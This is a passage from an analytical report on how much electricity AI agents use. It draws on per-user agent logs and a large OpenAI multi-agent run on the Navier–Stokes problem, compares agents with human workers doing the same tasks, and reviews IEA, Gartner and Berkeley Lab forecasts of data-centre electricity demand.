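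Vartziotis and colleagues avoided prices and modelled what the chips do. Since the chips fetch the stored context again for every new token, the energy for this reading is proportional to

**output tokens × context length**

A typical request in their log had 153,000 cached tokens, 804 fresh ones and 389 tokens of output. Generating each output token meant reading all the stored tokens, so the answer took about 60 million reads (389 × 154,000). Half as much output would have needed half as many reads, but the bill would have listed the same 153,000 cached tokens. A fixed energy per cached token, such as Couch's, doesn't account for this difference.

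The model estimates that this request uses 11.5 Wh. Assuming that the cached text uses no energy would lower the estimate to 0.66 Wh, and assuming that all of it is processed again would raise it to 30.1 Wh. Couch's factors give about 7 Wh.

For the full ten weeks, the model gives 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh that reflects uncertainty about the size of the commercial models. For the same work, EcoLogits, an open-source calculator that ignores input tokens, gives 10 kWh, and Couch's factors give about 63 kWh. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. Vartziotis and colleagues checked their model only against short, uncached requests, and they place their figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range. They also confirmed on three open-weight models that the time per output token rises almost linearly with context length, which supports the form of the equation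 but not the amount of energy per read.

The log-based estimates could be too high for other reasons. Couch deliberately used the most pessimistic of three sets of factors, and the set for medium-length contexts would halve his results. Outside estimates have also been too high before. The Watershed white paper cites one that put a medium-length Gemini prompt at 1.6 to 2.2 Wh, about seven to nine times the median that Google later measured. But the log-based estimates also leave out training, and Vartziotis and colleagues leave out idle machines as well. Hausfather omits his laptop, which draws about 50 watts, or 0.4 kWh over an eight-hour day. That is 13% of his agents' estimated use.

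As a rough check on the scale of his result, Couch divided his daily energy use by his daily spending, which gave about 75 Wh per dollar, and multiplied that by Anthropic's revenue of roughly $10 billion a year at the time. This gave an average of 85 megawatts for all the company's inference. A researcher at Epoch AI had independently estimated more than 80 megawatts. Because many customers pay a flat subscription, the check would probably reveal a hundredfold error but not a two- or threefold one.

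How people use agents also makes a large difference. In the log that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the average amount of cached text per call grew from 70,000 tokens at the start of a session to 372,000 at the end, mostly because new tasks included the record of earlier ones. Starting every task in a new session would have cut the estimated energy use by up to 61%, from 248 to 97 kWh. The saving could be smaller because an agent without the earlier record may need extra calls to recover information. The choice of model matters even more. With the same tokens, Anthropic's large Opus models would use about ten times as much energy as the small Haiku model, although Haiku might need more attempts.

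### From one user's day to gigawatts

Hausfather's 3 kWh a day is an average draw of 125 watts, with an uncertainty range of 50 to 246 watts. An average US household draws about 1,200 watts, so his agents add roughly a tenth to that. If a million people used agents as heavily, their agents would draw 125 megawatts, and if a hundred million did, the total would be 12.5 gigawatts.

Applying Couch's factors to all three logs shows how much of the variation comes from the way people work.

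| Log | Energy per typed prompt | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 8 Wh (median session) | 1.3 kWh (median day) |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | 63 Wh (average) | 1.2 kWh (average working day) |
| The Climate Brink | 167 Wh (average) | 3.4 kWh (average calendar day) |

Energy per prompt varies by a factor of 20, but energy per day varies by a factor of less than three. One person may type many short instructions and another a single long one, yet both may keep their agents busy for a similar part of the day. Medians and averages aren't strictly comparable, and Couch's average prompt must use more than 8 Wh because the long sessions raise the average. Still, energy per day seems a steadier basis for projections than energy per prompt.

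Most projections, however, start from a prompt or a task. Bahi's reference value for an agent task, 150 Wh, is Hausfather's average per typed prompt. In Bahi's heavy-use scenario, a billion people each run ten agent tasks a day. These tasks account for nearly all of the scenario's 63 gigawatts, since chat answers add only 0.3. Hausfather's uncertainty range for a prompt would put the total between 25 and 122 gigawatts. The total would be about 27 gigawatts at 63 Wh per task, as in the second row of the table, and less than 4 at Couch's 8 Wh.

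The three logs cover only three people, all technical professionals who use the same product. Hausfather and Couch describe themselves as unusually heavy users, while over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky. Multiplying a heavy user's day by a billion therefore describes a world in which nearly everyone uses agents as intensively as some programmers do. We can't tell from the logs how likely that is.

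The three logs also count every prompt, whatever the result, and none records how many tasks the agents finished correctly. Some of Hausfather's prompts were for making games for his daughter. A figure of 150 Wh per prompt therefore can't be compared directly with the laboratory figures for energy per successful task.

More disclosure would settle much of this. The Watershed white paper asks providers to publish the electricity each model uses per token, and argues that doing so would benefit them because real figures have usually been lower than outside estimates. Google's measurement of Gemini supports that argument for chat. Whether it holds for agents depends largely on how much energy it takes to read long cached contexts, which providers could measure on their own machines.

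### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The logs cover people who direct a few agents at a time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) reports a much larger deployment, in which about 10,000 agents worked at the same time, with hardly anyone directing them, and solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. They reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens.

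Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours. The true total is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the work. If all of them ran throughout, each generated about 41 tokens a second, which suggests that they were writing most of the time.

OpenAI gives no figure for energy or computing hardware, but several rough estimates are possible:

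- **From output tokens alone.** The simulations of long reasoning by Oviedo and colleagues imply about 780 Wh per million output tokens, and Couch's factor is 1,950. The run would then have used 0.10 to 0.25 gigawatt-hours (GWh).
- **From output and context.** If the agents reread as much text per output token as Hausfather's did, Couch's factors give 1.9 GWh.
- **From the number of agents.** One H100 for each agent would mean 880,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI puts the draw of an H100 at up to about 1,500 watts, including its share of the server and building, which gives up to 1.3 GWh.
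- **From the cost.** OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Epoch AI uses a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. If the cost was between $2 million and $9 million, and all of it went on chips that each drew 1,500 watts, the run used 1 to 9 GWh.

The full range is therefore about 0.1 to 9 GWh, which is what 10 to 850 average US households use in a year. Over the 88 hours, that is an average draw of 1 to 100 megawatts.

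The lowest estimate leaves out the energy used to read context and is almost certainly too low, unless OpenAI's internal model is much more efficient than the models the factors are based on. The 1.9 GWh estimate may be too high. OpenAI's agents produced about 48,000 output tokens per message, while the agents in Hausfather's log produced about 900 per model call. Even if a message involved several calls, OpenAI's agents probably used more of their energy for writing and less for rereading.

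The top of the range assumes that the executives meant the cost of the chips, but they may have meant the price a customer would pay, which includes OpenAI's margin. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. At that rate the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, which also fits "millions of dollars", and generating them could have used far less than 9 GWh of electricity. A figure of around 1 GWh is compatible with most of these assumptions, but none of the estimates is based on a measurement.

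The 300 billion tokens cover all the problems OpenAI's agents attempted, including other Millennium Prize problems. Counting the whole effort would make each estimate about 2.3 times as high. In one of the other attempts, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, or some 5,000 agent-hours. OpenAI then gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, a problem that took up to 176 times as many agent-hours.

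Hausfather's 125 watts is an average that includes nights, weekends and the hours when his agents were waiting for him. Agents that run without pause can draw much more. At one H100 each, agents in the Navier–Stokes run would have drawn up to 1,500 watts each around the clock. A billion agents drawing 1,500 watts each would need 1,500 gigawatts, about three times average US electricity demand. Even at the lowest estimate, 115 watts per agent, they would need 115 gigawatts. The "billions" of agents that Jassy predicts could draw far less than that if most of them are waiting most of the time, or if small models do most of the work.

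## Comparisons between agents and people doing the same work

To compare an agent with a person doing the same task, researchers estimate how long the person would take and multiply that by the power they attribute to the person. That power depends on what they count, and published figures differ by a factor of several hundred, so studies of similar work have reached opposite conclusions.

### What to count as the person's energy use

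*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with a modern GPU, which uses 1,000 watts or more. But the brain needs a body, and the whole body uses about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Office work also needs a computer, which draws about 50 watts in Hausfather's case.

Some researchers also count energy used in the person's office or home. *MADP* (2026), a comparison of AI and office workers processing documents, allots each worker ten square metres of office at 160 kWh per square metre a year. Spread over 220 eight-hour working days, that is about 900 watts. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) counts a share of the person's home electricity. The average American uses 4,437 kWh a year at home, a constant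 draw of about 500 watts. Counting all the energy used in the United States, including fuel for transport and industry, raises the figure to about 10,000 watts per person. The table shows how long a person would take to use 150 Wh, the central estimate for an agent task, under each choice of what to count.

| What counts | Power | Time to use 150 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 7.5 hours |
| Computer | 50 W | 3 hours |
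| Body | 100 W | 1.5 hours |
| Computer and body | 150 W | 1 hour |
| Share of US home electricity | 500 W | 18 minutes |
| Share of an office | 900 W | 10 minutes |
| Share of all US energy use | 10,000 W | 54 seconds |

The table treats energy from food, fuel and electricity as equivalent, but a power plant may burn two or three kilowatt-hours of fuel to produce one of electricity.

### The break-even task length

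Suppose an agent uses 150 Wh on a task that a person could do on a 50-watt computer. The computer would use 50 Wh if the person took one hour, 150 Wh if they took three, and 500 Wh if they took ten. Including the energy the person's body uses triples these figures to 150, 450 and 1,500 Wh. The agent therefore uses less energy if the task would take the person more than three hours, counting only the computer, or more than one hour, counting the body as well.

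The agent's energy use is uncertain. The Climate Brink gives a range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt, which a person's computer alone would use in 1.2 to 5.8 hours.

This assumes that the agent succeeds and that nobody has to check its work. Suppose instead that a person checks every result and redoes the failures. If the agent uses E watt-hours per attempt and succeeds with probability p, the person draws P watts, each check takes c hours and the task would take the person T hours, then the agent saves energy when

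**E + Pc + (1 − p)PT < PT, or T > (E/P + c) / p**

If each attempt takes half an hour to check and 75% of attempts succeed, the break-even point rises from three hours to about four hours and 40 minutes when only the person's computer is counted, and from one hour to two when the person's body is counted as well.

### Writing and illustrating

The best-known comparison dates from the early days of ChatGPT. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) estimated that a ChatGPT query caused 2.2 grams of greenhouse gas emissions, most of it a share of the model's training. They assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour, a rate attributed to Mark Twain, and so takes 0.8 hours to write a 250-word page. They then calculated 0.8 hours' share of the writer's annual carbon footprint, which came to about 1,400 grams per page for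 an average American and 180 grams for a resident of India.

Across two AI systems and two countries, AI's emissions per page were 130 to 1,500 times lower than a person's. For illustrations, they were 310 to 2,900 times lower, assuming a professional takes 3.2 hours per illustration.

Nearly all of the writer's 1,400 grams would have been emitted even if the person had spent the time doing something else. The laptop accounted for only 27 grams, about 12 times as much as the query. That 12-fold advantage holds only if AI produces the page in a single query. An agent that used 150 Wh to research and revise the same page would use two and a half times the laptop's 60 Wh.

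In an article by UC Irvine (2023), Tomlinson said of AI, "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck," but he argued that a human is the right benchmark because AI takes the role of a human collaborator.

Ren and colleagues attributed less energy to the person and used a newer model, Llama-3-70B. They estimated that a 500-word page took the model 0.020 kWh and an American 0.85 kWh, counting only the person's home electricity. The American therefore used 44 times as much energy as the model, and would have used about 860 times as much with all energy use included. An Indian resident's share of home electricity was 0.066 kWh, only 3.4 times the model's use. Four attempts by the model would therefore use more energy than the Indian writer but far less than the American. Both people write the same page at the same speed, so the difference between them reflects their home electricity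 use, not how efficiently they work.

### Programming

*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) compared manual coding with GPT-4-assisted coding on 12 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Including repeated queries, the assisted work had on average 32.7 times the carbon footprint of the manual work.

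Cheung and colleagues counted only a laptop drawing 4 watts in the programmer's footprint. Tomlinson and colleagues assigned an American emissions equal to those from running about 3,800 watts of equipment, at the carbon intensity they used for electricity. Assuming a 50-watt computer instead of the laptop would lower Cheung and colleagues' ratio to roughly 3, provided the laptop made up little of the total footprint of the AI-assisted work. Most of the footprint of their queries was an estimated share of GPT-4's training, which is much less certain than the electricity used to answer the queries.

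Newer coding agents work with less help, so their failures matter more. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the energy use of three models from their token counts. The table adds break-even times against a 50-watt computer, calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Energy per attempt | Tasks solved | Break-even, no checking | Break-even, 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7 Wh | 68.9% | 1.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
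| GPT-5.3-codex | 29.2 Wh | 81.2% | 0.7 hours | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3 Wh | 25.0% | 0.2 hours | 2.2 hours |

The smallest model has the lowest break-even time if automatic tests catch its mistakes, and the highest if a person has to catch them. Each attempt uses very little electricity, but three quarters of them fail, and without automatic tests a person has to spend time at a computer finding out which.

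### Professional tasks in 44 occupations

The broadest evidence on agents comes from *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026). The study used 220 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals such as engineers, lawyers and nurses produced documents, spreadsheets or code and recorded how long they took. Agents attempted the same tasks on hardware with metered energy use, and another AI model judged the results without being told which were human. The study credited an agent with saving time only if its result was at least as good as the professional's, but it counted the energy used in every attempt.

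With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, an agent used 0.430 megajoules (119 Wh) per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time, or about 73 Wh per hour saved. The agent uses less energy than the expert only if an hour of the expert's work takes more than 73 Wh. It does if we count both the expert's body and a 50-watt computer, but not if we count the computer alone. The same conversion gives the other figures in the table.

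| Comparison | Energy per expert hour saved |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, all occupations | 73 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, software developers | 38 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, office and administrative work | 151 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, lawyers | 185 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, four attempts per task | 239 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, against experts who use AI | 207 Wh |
| Gemma 4 31B, all occupations | 26 Wh |

In software development, the agent uses less energy than the person's computer alone. In legal work, it uses more than the person's computer and body combined, partly because the lawyers' tasks were short. These differences are rough because each occupation had only five tasks.

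Running every task four times quadrupled energy use but raised the value of the successful work by only 26%. An operator who stopped after the first success would waste less energy, if there were a reliable way to recognise a success.

Many people now use AI at work, so the comparison with experts who use it is more realistic. These experts took 23% less time on average, and GLM 5.2 matched their results only about half as often as it matched those of unaided experts. However, the 207 Wh excludes the electricity used by the experts' chatbots. Counting it would make the comparison more favorable to the agent.

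The choice of model and hardware can matter as much as the choice between agent and person. The smaller Gemma 4 31B used 27 Wh per task and saved about two thirds as much time as GLM 5.2 did. Qwen3.6-27B used 143 Wh on eight H100 chips but only about 44 Wh on one, and the value of its output was nearly the same. Using eight chips cut the completion time by only 22%.

The meters covered chips and memory but not cooling or other building overhead, which makes the agents look better. Zeinali and colleagues also subtracted the agent's running time from the hours saved, which makes the agents look worse, because a person could do other work while the agent ran. The AI judge is another source of error, since it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 results.

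### Altman on the energy it takes to raise a human

On 20 February 2026, an interviewer in New Delhi asked Sam Altman about AI's electricity use. Altman replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He mentioned 20 years of life and food, then the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the comparison.

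Raising a person to age 20 takes about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) of food energy, at 100 watts. Tomlinson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at 1,287 MWh, or about 73 upbringings. The website Foxxe Labs gives 21,600 MWh for a later model, Llama 3.1 405B, or more than 1,200 upbringings. But a trained model can serve millions of people at once, while an upbringing produces one worker. Spread over 40 years of full-time work, the 17.5 MWh adds about 250 watts to the worker's power use during working hours, more than the computer and body use together.

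Including the energy used in human evolution does little to change the comparison. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the energy it took to produce human knowledge counts toward the totals for both agents and people.

Altman also said that the fair comparison is between a person answering a question and a model that is already trained, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure. This is consistent with the figures for chat, where an answer that uses 0.34 Wh takes as much energy as a human body uses in 12 seconds. An agent task at 150 Wh takes as much as the body uses in an hour and a half, so whether the agent uses less energy than a person depends on how long the person would need for the same task.

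### Whether the person's energy use stops

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a person still eats, heats a home and travels after an agent takes over their task. The agent's electricity use therefore adds to the person's resource use, unless some other activity falls. For this reason, Hausfather describes his own agent use as a net new source of emissions.

Suppose someone works eight hours a day at a 50-watt computer, using 400 Wh. An agent takes over a three-hour task and uses 150 Wh, the same amount the computer uses in three hours. If the person fills the time with other work at the computer, total use rises 38%, to 550 Wh. If the person switched the computer off for that time instead, the total would stay at 400 Wh.

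When an AI agent takes over a person's work, little besides the person's computer can be switched off within a day. Over several years, a firm might give up office space, and if the job disappears, so does the commute. The person still needs food and home heating, but may consume less of other things if they lose income. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may use their freed time in ways that cause new emissions. Ren and colleagues think AI is unlikely to simply replace people.

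Defenders of the comparison can reply that it should measure the extra energy used per extra unit of output. In the example, the person and the agent together produce eleven hours' worth of work for 550 Wh, which is still 50 Wh per hour. Another person would also have used energy to do the additional three hours of work.

This is a good reply, but it justifies counting much less of a person's resource use than most of the published ratios do. If an existing employee works longer, the extra energy is mainly that of the computer and perhaps the lights. A new employee may also need a desk and a commute. Both would eat and heat their homes without the job. Ren and colleagues defend counting more by arguing that an employer is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life". That may be a fair way to assign responsibility for emissions, but the emissions from the person's food and home heating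 would continue if the job ended.

Agents could also save energy outside the task itself. Zhu and Zhu propose measuring how many joules of other energy use each joule of computing eliminates, with cargo ship routing as an example. A better route saves fuel whether or not the human planner keeps a job. They give rough magnitudes for shipping but no measurements, and they warn that growth in computing could eventually overtake the savings.

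Hausfather, a heavy user, logged his agents' energy use at 3 kWh a day, as much as a 50-watt computer uses in 60 hours. To break even with people working at such computers, the agents would have to replace 60 hours of human work every day, or 20 if the energy used by the workers' bodies is also counted. Work that nobody would otherwise have done may be valuable, but it doesn't replace any human energy use.

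## Statistics and forecasts of data-centre electricity

No statistical office or company publishes how much electricity AI agents use. The nearest figures are estimates for whole data centres, which also run websites, company databases and every other kind of AI. These estimates give an upper limit on how much electricity agents use today, and the accompanying forecasts show how much computing the industry expects to sell.

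### How analysts estimate the total

Public data on individual data centres are patchy, so analysts start from equipment sales. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the method over two decades, and the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, applies it to the world. Market-research firms supply the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. From the servers' typical lifetime, the IEA works out how many are still running. It then estimates the average power of each type of server as

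**average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power**

where utilisation is the share of the server's computing capacity in use. The IEA adds storage and network equipment, multiplies by PUE to include cooling and power conversion, and multiplies by the hours in a year.

Suppose an AI server draws at most 8 kilowatts and 2 when idle. At 60% utilisation, it draws 5.6 kilowatts on average. With a PUE of 1.3, it uses 64 MWh a year, and a million such servers use 64 terawatt-hours (TWh). Raising utilisation to 80% would increase electricity use by 21% with no new servers. The IEA takes its utilisation rates, lifetimes and server power from American estimates and applies them worldwide, so any error in those estimates also affects its figures for other countries.

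This calculation doesn't include tasks or tokens. It treats a server that runs agents the same as an equally busy server that generates video, so the statistics can't separate the two.

Two other kinds of evidence offer a partial check on the IEA's estimates. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the IEA's world total for data centres, though the IEA had to derive Amazon's share from figures on its water use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* describes a Harvard-led study of 403 American hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that serve the biggest technology companies. They used 82 TWh in the twelve months from May 2024. If the United States has the same share of hyperscale electricity as of all data-centre electricity, the IEA's model implies that American hyperscale sites used 73 TWh in 2024 and 92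 TWh in 2025. These figures agree well with the study, but the American share of hyperscale electricity is probably larger, which would raise them.

### World totals

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That is an average draw of 55 gigawatts and about 1.7% of world electricity use, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Total world use grew by 3%.

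In the IEA's central projection, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centres, which contain large numbers of accelerators, use about 465 TWh, more than three times their 2025 level, which implies that they used at most 155 TWh in 2025. They account for roughly two thirds of the projected growth. Their consumption grew by 50% in 2025, but tripling it in five years requires average growth of only about 25% a year, so the projection assumes a marked slowdown.

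Gartner (2026), in a forecast from June, starts a little lower and ends higher, with 447 TWh in 2025, 565 in 2026, 702 in 2027 and over 1,200 in 2030. It also separates AI servers from conventional ones:

| Use of electricity | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 193 TWh | 195 TWh | 200 TWh |
| AI servers | 95 TWh | 175 TWh | 258 TWh |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 TWh | 195 TWh | 243 TWh |

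Electricity use by conventional servers hardly grows in these figures. If AI servers account for a proportional share of the electricity used by cooling and other infrastructure, their total was about 147 TWh in 2025, close to the IEA's figure for AI-focused centres. The same calculation gives 267 TWh for 2026, or 47% of the total for all data centres. This may be somewhat too high, since new AI centres usually have less overhead than older buildings.

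The IEA's and Gartner's figures differ by 8% for 2025 and by at least 27% for 2030. This may be partly because they treat shortages differently. The IEA builds delays in grid connections and chip production into its central projection, while Gartner warns that grid supply won't be sufficient for the growth it forecasts.

### Two American estimates from one method

Estimates for the United States differ more, even when the method is the same. The IEA estimates that American data centres used 224 TWh in 2025 and will use 426 TWh in 2030. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest update from Berkeley Lab, projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Its full range is 521 to 843 TWh, so the IEA's figure is 95 TWh below the low end.

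*US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) describes the Berkeley Lab estimate as a possible doubling. That suggests a starting level of around 325 TWh, and the two models may already differ in their estimates of current use.

Smith and colleagues also changed their main assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the reference case | US electricity use in 2030 |
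|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh |
| Fewer installations of computing equipment | 578 TWh |
| Shorter lifetime of AI chips | 590 TWh |
| More specialised graphics chips | 664 TWh |
| Higher idle power and utilisation of AI servers | 782 TWh |

The largest change comes from how heavily the servers are used. Agents can keep working when no one is waiting for an answer, so a population of agents that ran through the night could substantially raise the electricity use of chips that companies had already installed.

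### The IEA's four cases

The IEA publishes four cases instead of a single forecast. These cover agents through general assumptions about AI adoption, and none specifies how many agents there are or how many tasks they perform.

- **Base:** Energy-intensive uses such as agents spread widely in the near term, but shortages of equipment and grid connections limit growth.
- **Lift-Off:** People and companies adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and grid operators gradually clear the shortages.
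- **High Efficiency:** Demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case, but companies use smaller and more efficient models and may move some computing out of data centres and onto local devices.
- **Headwinds:** Adoption is slower, AI companies struggle to earn back their investments, and local constraints delay construction.

| Case | 2030 | 2035 | Growth per year, 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh | 4.8% |
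| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh | 10.2% |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh | 3.1% |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | 942 TWh | 2.5% |

The highest case is 21% above the lowest in 2030 and 74% above it in 2035. Until 2030, shortages limit the highest case, while construction already under way supports the lowest. Industry projections of server shipments also reach only about five years ahead. After 2030, factories and grids will have had time to expand, and electricity use depends on the amount and type of AI that people want. The IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory.

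In all four cases, data centres grow more slowly after 2030 than in 2025. In the Base Case, annual growth falls from an average of 14% before 2030 to under 5% afterwards. If agents spread fastest in the 2030s, even the Lift-Off Case could prove too low.

The High Efficiency Case is weak evidence that better technology can keep agents frugal. It lowers electricity use by 8% in 2030 and 15% in 2035 compared with the Base Case, but the net saving comes entirely from companies' own data centres, which are the least likely to house large numbers of agents. These centres are typically smaller and less efficient, and in 2035 they use 37 TWh instead of 234 TWh. Hyperscale centres use slightly more than in the Base Case (480 TWh instead of 466 TWh), as do centres that rent out space or computing. The case also holds demand for AI fixed, which rules out a rebound effect.

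The IEA's indicative figures for one agent task, with four to six successive calls to a 70-billion-parameter model, are about 1.1 Wh of GPU electricity without extended reasoning and about 50 Wh with it. The 150 Wh average in Hausfather's log is for heavier tasks and covers more of the equipment. The projections depend on how many chips the industry expects to sell, rather than on multiplying a per-task figure by a number of tasks. Chip orders in turn depend on what buyers expect agents to need.

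### World shares and local shares

Data centres use under 2% of the world's electricity, but their local load can be heavy because companies build them close together. The IEA defines a cluster as data centres within about 100 kilometres that have a combined designed capacity of at least 500 megawatts. Such clusters contain around 60% of world data-centre capacity, and in some states, cities or regions data centres use as much as 20–30% of the electricity.

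Dublin has one of Europe's five main data-centre clusters, and Northern Virginia has the largest in the world. Nearly all of Virginia's planned capacity would extend the existing cluster, whereas most of Texas's would form new clusters around cities such as Dallas and Houston and near sources of energy. 60% of the world's people live in countries that together have 9% of global data-centre capacity.

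New AI data centres still tend to be near cities, although many don't need to be close to their users and so have more choice of location than older kinds. The IEA examined 21 very large AI sites in the United States, with planned capacities of 0.6 to 5 gigawatts each. Nineteen were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many of these sites, once finished, will draw far more power than the nearby city.

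Local forecasts of data-centre electricity use are less reliable than world forecasts. In some countries, a single proposed site would have more capacity than all existing data centres combined, so its cancellation could make the country's forecast badly wrong. Worldwide, cancellations and additions partly offset each other.

### The Texas connection queue

The developer of a large data centre must apply for a grid connection, and the grid operator then studies whether the grid can carry the load. Lists of these applications seem to show future demand directly. In Texas, the list for large users stood at about 63 gigawatts in December 2024, around three quarters of it for data centres. It reached 130 gigawatts four months later and over 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state's record peak demand, across all users, is 85 gigawatts.

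The IEA cites 160 gigawatts of requests in Texas from data centres alone. Data centres worldwide use an average of about 48% of their installed capacity over a year. If Texas granted every request and developers filled the sites to that level, they would use around 670 TWh a year. That is more than Smith and colleagues' high forecast for data centres in the entire United States in 2030, so the list of requests can't be a forecast for Texas.

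Some applications for grid connections are speculative, and many projects will never go ahead. Those that do often request more capacity than they need at first and take several years to use it all. Grid operators have begun to ask for larger upfront payments and evidence that a project is ready, which should remove some of the weakest applications.

The same is happening outside Texas. Data-centre requests in the Canadian province of Alberta reached 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator set a temporary limit of 1.2 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

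Construction is better evidence of data-centre growth than developers' applications. The IEA estimates from satellite images that the 21 American AI sites had over 6 gigawatts of capacity built by early 2026, three times as much as 18 months before. This capacity is a small fraction of what developers have requested in Texas alone.

### How well past forecasts have done

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of US grid electricity within about ten years. In 2018, data centres used 1.9% of US electricity, as Arshad (2026) notes in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. The comparison isn't exact, because the prediction also covered home and office computers, but reasonably allowing for them would not close the gap. Computing grew enormously in those years, while its electricity use stayed nearly flat for much of the 2010s.

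Errors of this kind are easy to make with today's numbers. Gartner puts the growth in AI servers' electricity use at 84% in 2026. If that rate continued for four more years, AI servers would use about 2,000 TWh in 2030, not counting cooling. Gartner forecasts little more than half that amount for all data centres, including cooling.

Recent forecasts have mostly moved upwards. Gartner (2025) expected 980 TWh in 2030, and seven months later raised this to over 1,200. Its estimate for 2025 barely changed (448 TWh, then 447), so the revision reflects higher expected growth rather than a corrected starting point. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the research firm BloombergNEF has made larger changes. Its forecast of US data-centre demand in 2035 grew to about two and a half times its original size in 15 months, from about 78 gigawatts in April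 2025 to 106 in December and 194 in July 2026.

The Berkeley Lab forecasts are harder to compare because they are for different years. The lab first projected that data centres would use 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity by 2028. It now projects 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. The new reference case is 11.8%, slightly below the old upper limit for 2028, so much of the apparent increase comes from the later date.

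Some early evidence also supports the forecasters. The IEA's Base Case for 2030 has stayed close to 950 TWh since April 2025, and growth in 2025 matched its projection. In *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (December 2024), the US Department of Energy expected American use to double or triple by 2028. By the IEA's estimates, it rose from 154 TWh in 2023 to 224 TWh in 2025, about 21% a year. Five years at that pace would multiply it by about two and a half.

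However, a forecast's accuracy over one or two years is weak evidence that it will be right about 2030. Today's forecasters have an advantage over Huber and Mills because they can count the chips that factories expect to ship. But several rely on similar shipment data, so if the orders turn out to be excessive, their forecasts will all be too high.

### What share of the total agents could use

Based on Gartner's figures, agents could use at most about 267 TWh in 2026, the total for all AI servers including their share of cooling. That total also covers training, experiments, chat, image and video generation, and content recommendation. According to the IEA, most AI electricity now goes to running models rather than training them.

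Even ten billion chat queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use less than 1% of all data-centre electricity. Agents could use much more, and the figures from logs and from the IEA give a sense of how much:

| Assumed use of agents | Electricity per year | Share of all data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people at 3 kWh a day | 1.1 TWh | 0.2% |
| 10 million people at 3 kWh a day | 11 TWh | 1.9% |
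| 1 billion tasks a day at 50 Wh | 18 TWh | 3.2% |
| 1 billion tasks a day at 150 Wh | 55 TWh | 9.7% |
| 100 million people at 3 kWh a day | 110 TWh | 19% |

The last row is hard to believe for 2026. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June, as Ostrovsky reports, and for that row to be right, one in ten would have to use agents as intensively as Hausfather does. A billion agent tasks a day is more plausible, because ChatGPT alone received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and companies also run agents that start without a prompt.

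As another rough check, Couch's estimate of 75 Wh per dollar of tokens implies that every $100 billion of annual spending would correspond to 7.5 TWh, or 1.3% of the 2026 total. The figure would be higher for subscribers who pay less than the list price, since they get more tokens per dollar.

These figures are consistent with agents using about 1% to 10% of data-centre electricity in 2026, or about 2% to 20% of what AI servers use. The share was probably lower in 2025, because agents were less common and AI servers used little more than half as much electricity. The 2026 range is a judgement based on energy estimates from a few unusually active users.

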